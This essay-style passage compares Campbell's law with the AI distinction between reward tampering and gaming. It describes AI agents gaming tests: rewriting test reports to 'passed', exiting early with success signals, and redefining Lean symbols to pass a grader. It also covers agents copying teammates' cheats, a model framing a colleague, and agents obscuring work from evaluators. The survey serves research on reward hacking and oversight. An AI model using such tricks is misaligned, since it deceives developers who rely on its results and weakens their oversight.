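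The best evidence that Campbell anticipated the AI distinction between tampering and gaming is his judgment that Skolnick's detectives had corrupted both the clearance rate and the justice they administered. His other cases suggest that either effect can occur without the other, since he mentions only damage to the figures in Nixon's crackdown and only damage to production in the nail factories. Tampering and gaming can also occur separately, and they need different remedies.

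Case by case, however, the two pairs match less well.

### Harm to the work, or only failure to do it

Campbell's second law predicts harm, whereas an AI system that games its reward may just leave things as they were. The circling boat in the racing game never finishes the course, but it would not have finished without a reward either. The developer receives a function that works for only three months, but had no function before. If the agent had overwritten a working function with this one, it would have done harm in Campbell's sense.

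El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) name this difference in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They proved that which version holds depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. If such discrepancies are fairly common, optimising the measure can work against the goal. Campbell's second law resembles the strong version, whereas gaming can be either.

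Whether there is anything to harm also depends on what the worker wanted in the first place. In a model by Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, an agent divides limited effort between qualities that its evaluators measure and qualities that they don't. Each quality is worth *w* to the designer, and a measured one also earns a reward *r*. The agent behaves as if a measured quality were worth

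*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

and an unmeasured one only (1 − *λ*)*w*. The number *λ* is near 0 if the agent mostly shares the designer's aims and near 1 if it mostly follows the evaluation.

Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between passing tests, which the developer measures, and making its code readable, which nobody measures. The quality of each equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The developer values each unit of either quality at 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each unit of test quality. An agent with *λ* = 0 spends five hours on each, for a total quality of √5 + √5 = 4.47. An agent with *λ* = 0.5 values passing tests at 1 and readability at 0.5, so it spends eight hours on tests and two on readability, and the total falls to √8 + √2 = 4.24. Wang and Huang proved that, under their assumptions, such a loss always occurs if *λ* is above 0 and the evaluation misses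 anything that matters.

They measure the loss against an agent that fully shares the designer's aims. A teacher may be close to that before the district starts paying for scores, so for the teacher the loss is the kind of harm Campbell predicted. An AI model with no training would write no useful code, so for the model 4.24 is a great improvement, even though it falls short of 4.47.

### Which side coaching belongs on

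AI researchers are distinguishing two ways to get a misleading score, while Campbell was distinguishing damage to the score from damage to the work. In the earlier notation, *M* is the reported value, *H* the honest reading and *G* the state of the process. Tampering mostly makes *M* differ from *H*, and gaming mostly makes *H* differ from *G*. Campbell's second law is about a fall in *G* itself.

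The two pairs don't match on coaching. Campbell treated the coached tests' lost value as damage to the indicator, as he did the unrecorded burglaries. The nearest equivalent in AI is code fitted to visible tests, which researchers usually class as gaming, whereas they class altering the tests as tampering. Tampering can also damage the work, since an agent that rewrites a project's tests leaves later programmers with tests that no longer catch mistakes.

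Coaching arguably belongs with tampering after all. Campbell thought achievement tests might be valuable "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". This is a condition for trusting a measurement, like those in Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering, and a teacher who drills last year's questions violates it. The drilling also changes how pupils' answers relate to what they know, much as fake diamonds change how the camera's picture relates to the grid.

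Manheim and Garrabrant offer some support for this, because they classify both training in test-taking and altering marks as causal Goodhart effects. In the training example, pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. Suppose each score is the sum of this general skill, with a variance of 3, and something specific to the test, with a variance of 1. The correlation between the tests is then 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking until the variance of the skill drops to 1, everyone's scores may rise, but the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the overall outcome need not be worse than before.

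Still, calling this tampering stretches the term too far. Pupils are supposed to learn, and any lesson changes their answers. If normal teaching is a condition for trusting a test, then normal production could be a condition for trusting a factory's scales, and a factory that made only large nails would have tampered with its scales. Campbell's condition also depends on teachers' aims, whereas Everitt and colleagues' definition applies regardless of what the agent intended. Campbell saw that a test can become untrustworthy even when nobody has altered the answer sheets, but he did not develop this into a separate category.

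### Many people under pressure

Campbell was writing about institutions, where the officer who misfiles a complaint, the detective who bargains with a burglar and the chief who demands a better clearance rate are different people with different interests. In AI, definitions of tampering and gaming usually involve one agent and one reward.

Cheating becomes common in different ways in a police force and in reinforcement learning. If 100 officers each independently have a 1 per cent chance of falsifying a report this month, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent, even though nearly all of them are honest. Cheating may stay rare unless superiors reward it or colleagues copy it. In reinforcement learning, one successful cheat earns a high reward, so training can turn a rare accident into the agent's usual method.

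In an institution, the people who distort the work may not be the ones who falsify the record. *The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) reports on 41 interviews at eight British hospital trusts and the bodies that dealt with them. Many junior doctors did not know what the performance measures were, so they could hardly have manipulated them. But managers could "massage" figures that doctors and nurses had recorded truthfully. A finance director at a health authority, which bought care from the local trust, admitted colluding with the trust to misrepresent its efficiency.

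AI agents increasingly work in groups too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. One agent noticed that the grader blocked only four commands and let agents define their own notation. An agent could therefore redefine the symbols in an unproven conjecture, making it trivially true without changing its text. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

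The false proofs also made the library less useful, so this case involves both a false record and damage to the work. Other cases involve only one of these, or neither. Goddard and colleagues' interviewees described moving patients to a "pending list", a waiting list for the waiting list. They also said hospitals employed "hello nurses" to meet a five-minute target in emergency departments. Some trusts treated all their cataract patients, which shortened the list fairly cheaply but left people who needed more expensive operations waiting.

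| | Process not shown to be worse | Process worse |
|---|---|---|
| Record false | Stolen goods undervalued at $49; patients on a "pending list"; tests altered in a throwaway coding exercise | False confessions to burglaries; false proofs in a shared library |
| Record true | Coached pupils who know as much as before; "hello nurses"; the boat that circles to hit blocks | Soviet nail production; job training cut short in June; another team's file deleted to free up storage |

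The cataract operations belong in the bottom row, but their column depends on whether they delayed treatment for patients with greater need. Tampering falls mostly in the top row and gaming mostly in the bottom one. Campbell's second law covers the right-hand column, which contains examples of both tampering and gaming.

### How AI researchers use Campbell's name

Manheim and Garrabrant quote Campbell's whole sentence in a footnote, but they model only the corrupted measure. They place his law under adversarial Goodhart effects, in which an agent acts knowing how someone else, the regulator, will use a metric. Their model is

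*M*ᴿ = *G*ᴿ + *X*  and  *M*ᴬ = *G*ᴬ × *X*.

The regulator wants *G*ᴿ but sees only *M*ᴿ, which includes an error *X*. The agent wants *G*ᴬ and selects first, keeping the options for which *G*ᴬ × *X* is high.

Suppose a publisher can offer a school district four equally good mathematics courses. The publisher cares about profit (*G*ᴬ), and the district will choose the course with the highest trial score.

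| Course | Publisher's profit | Error in the trial score | Profit × error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If the publisher offered all four courses, A and C would tie for the highest score, and the district might pick C, which is unprofitable. So the publisher offers only A and D, and the district picks A. Nobody has falsified a score or made any course worse. The publisher has only limited the choices so that picking the highest score also serves its own goal. The model therefore doesn't involve Campbell's second law.

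Something closer to his second law appears under the name "cobra effect". In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, so the dead snakes they turned in were real, but India ended up with more cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify altered marks separately as "metric manipulation", a causal effect, if the teacher who changes them is also the one using the metric. If the teacher is an agent working under someone else's metric, as in the situation Campbell was writing about, they treat the case as adversarial.

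Wang and Huang use the names differently. In their "Goodhart regime", an agent takes the evaluation as given and shifts effort towards whatever it measures. In their "Campbell regime", the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They exclude changes to the evaluator's code, so an agent that edits its tests, the plainest kind of tampering, doesn't fit their description.

Compared with what Campbell and Goodhart wrote, these labels are nearly reversed. Campbell illustrated distorted work with Blau's employment officers, who shifted effort towards what their office measured. Goodhart wrote about a measure that stops tracking what it once did, which is closer to the "Campbell regime". Other writers don't separate corrupted indicators from distorted work. A London School of Economics blog post describes police who leave crimes unrecorded and surgeons who refuse difficult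 patients, and calls both gaming.

### A threshold between the two regimes

Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent moves from one regime to the other once it is capable enough. They first assume that as an agent becomes more capable, evaluators cover no more of its work, and may cover less, because the work becomes longer and more complicated. This is plausible for a large program but doubtful for a formal proof, which a computer can check no matter how clever its author is. They accept that formal verification might cover everything that matters. But the DeepMind agents redefined symbols, which shows that someone still has to check that the computer is testing the right statement.

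They also assume that the agent can spend effort making itself harder to evaluate. Suppose *e* hours of real work earn 10√*e* points, and each hour spent obscuring the work earns 1 point. Another hour of real work is worth about 5/√*e* points, which is more than 1 until the agent has done 25 hours. So an agent with 16 hours will do only real work, while an agent with 36 hours will do 25 hours of real work and spend the other 11 obscuring it.

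The threshold exists because the first hours of real work are very valuable, while the first hour of obscuring is worth only a point. If the first hours of both were extremely valuable, the agent would do some of each from the start. Wang and Huang also have not shown in general that the agent crosses the threshold only once as capability grows, which is one reason they call this a conjecture.

In the example, the developer merely stops gaining when the agent has more than 25 hours. Wang and Huang also conjecture that results may get worse just above the threshold, which they call a capability trap. Current evidence on cheating does not settle whether this happens. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the most capable models cheated least, but developers had trained the models differently, and the tests did not measure whether models made their work harder to judge.

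### Closer forerunners than Campbell

Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, identified eight such consequences. One is misrepresentation, the deliberate manipulation of data, which Smith divided into fraud and creative reporting, where people exploit their discretion over how to record an event. Misrepresentation is close to a false record and to tampering with records in AI.

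Smith also listed "gaming", but meant something narrower than AI researchers do. Goddard and colleagues, who used Smith's categories, explain it mainly through the Soviet practice of basing each year's target on the previous year's results. A manager who did very well would face a harder target the next year, so managers had a reason to hold back. One British trust began near the top of an efficiency table and then deliberately let its ranking fall so it could get credit for improving later.

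AI gaming more closely matches what Goddard and colleagues call *measure fixation*, in which managers improve the reported measure but lose sight of its purpose. For example, a "hello nurse" may satisfy a five-minute target without getting anyone treated sooner. Misrepresentation and measure fixation can both produce a good score without making the work worse, so they are a closer forerunner of tampering and gaming than Campbell's two laws, although Smith did not single them out as a pair.

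The categories were hard to apply even to hospitals. Goddard and colleagues put the "pending list" under *tunnel vision*, the neglect of whatever is not measured, although it looks more like misrepresentation. They also report that a medical director suggested making up the figures on patients' complaints, because classifying the complaints properly would take five hours and he thought the exercise worthless. The figures would have been false, but he wanted to save time rather than look better.

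In *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing*, Nichols and Berliner (2005) explicitly say that Campbell's law has two parts, one about the validity of indicators and the other about the organisations and people who work with them. They also report that George Madaus compared the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in that the higher the stakes, the less certain anyone can be about what a test score means.

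Their evidence comes mainly from hundreds of news stories. In one, a Texas administrator gave weak pupils the wrong identification numbers so that their scores would not count towards the district's average. In another, a Florida teacher taught children a rigid format for the essay in the state test. This did not falsify any scores, but it was poor training for young writers. Nichols and Berliner found similar cases in business. Until 1992, Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs, and mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work. Such stories show that these practices occur, but not how often, since newspapers have little reason to report on a school where testing went normally.

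Nichols and Berliner give a good reading of Campbell but a poor precedent for the AI distinction. They separate two things that pressure can damage, while the AI distinction separates two kinds of act, tampering and gaming. The Texas administrator corrupted the indicator and was also a corrupted educator, so a single act falls under both parts of their reading. But by writing about corrupted educators as well as corrupted education, they raised the possibility that pursuing a number could change whoever pursues it, which AI researchers have since tested.

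### Whether cheating changes the cheat

Campbell suggested something like this about Lieutenant Calley at My Lai: "His goals had been corrupted by the worship of a quantitative indicator". Campbell had no way to find out what Calley would have wanted without the body count. AI researchers can come closer to making that kind of comparison, because they can train copies of the same model with and without an opportunity to cheat.

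Anthropic published such a study in 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. It found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce this result with publicly available models. They copied three tricks from Anthropic's study: making every comparison come out as equal, ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran, and changing the test report to "passed". All three are much closer to tampering than to gaming, so neither study shows what happens to a model that learns something milder, like coaching.

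Golechha and colleagues told some models about the tricks and asked the models not to use them. They taught others about the tricks by training them on roughly 70,000 invented articles, research papers and blog posts. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the effect on their other behaviour varied.

One version of Olmo, an open model, framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials on one test. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the tests was only 12.8 per cent, and a copy trained without the opportunity to cheat had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the increase was not clearly significant, though it was for a larger Olmo model. In two of the four models, the invented documents alone increased misbehaviour before any training on the tasks, which Anthropic had not found. When the researchers combined the two ways of introducing the tricks, the largest model misbehaved less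 after training.

Learning to cheat can thus make a model worse in other ways, but does not reliably do so. The study also differs from Calley's case because, if Campbell was right, Calley's corrupted goal was still the number itself.

Vaid studied agents that received no new training. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade them to get around the test and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

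One of these experiments comes close to testing Campbell's first law. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read a sentence saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents working in teams, who did not see this sentence and had no earlier work to look at, cheated in 4 of 68. Telling agents that the test results would decide the outcome may have made them more willing to cheat, as Campbell would have expected. But the groups also differed in whether agents worked alone, and an agent could have taken the sentence as permission to cheat.

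Correcting the record helped only partly. When a note explained that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system accepted the cheat than afterwards. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

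Vaid's results are weaker evidence that cheating changes the agent that does it. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier work. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, but all 3,055 agents that moved on to a second problem in these networks followed the rules. The agents seem to have been responding to their immediate context rather than changing in a lasting way. Because Vaid counted all kinds of cheating together, the experiments don't show whether tampering or gaming spreads more easily.

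### Resemblance and influence

Little of this work drew on Campbell's paper. Manheim and Garrabrant knew his law, but they warn that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed" by Campbell, Goodhart and others. They took their four main categories from an earlier discussion by Garrabrant. Krakovna and Kumar used Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, which links the AI distinction indirectly to Campbell, but they relied on its causal and extremal categories, not the adversarial one where Campbell's law appears.

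Wang and Huang named a regime after Campbell, but they cite neither his paper nor Goodhart's. Their mathematics comes from Holmström and Milgrom. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, used both names for a different problem, in which a decision-maker tries to influence something that is correlated with the goal but does not reliably cause it. Someone who pushed up a barometer's needle to bring good weather would be making this mistake. In Ashton's example, one standard training method led to this mistake and another did not. It can happen without anyone being under pressure, so it is quite different from either of Campbell's laws.

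Vaid explains the spread of cheating with research by Solomon Asch, Robert Cialdini and others on how people follow what their group does or approves of. This research is in social psychology, the field Campbell trained in, but Vaid does not cite him.

The two pairs are probably similar because police chiefs and AI developers face the same problem. Both reward results that they cannot check completely, and both have found that a good figure may come from a false record or from the wrong kind of work. Campbell's sentence has been in the AI literature since at least 2018 and may have influenced people who never cited it, but there is no sign in the citations that the distinction between tampering and gaming came from him.
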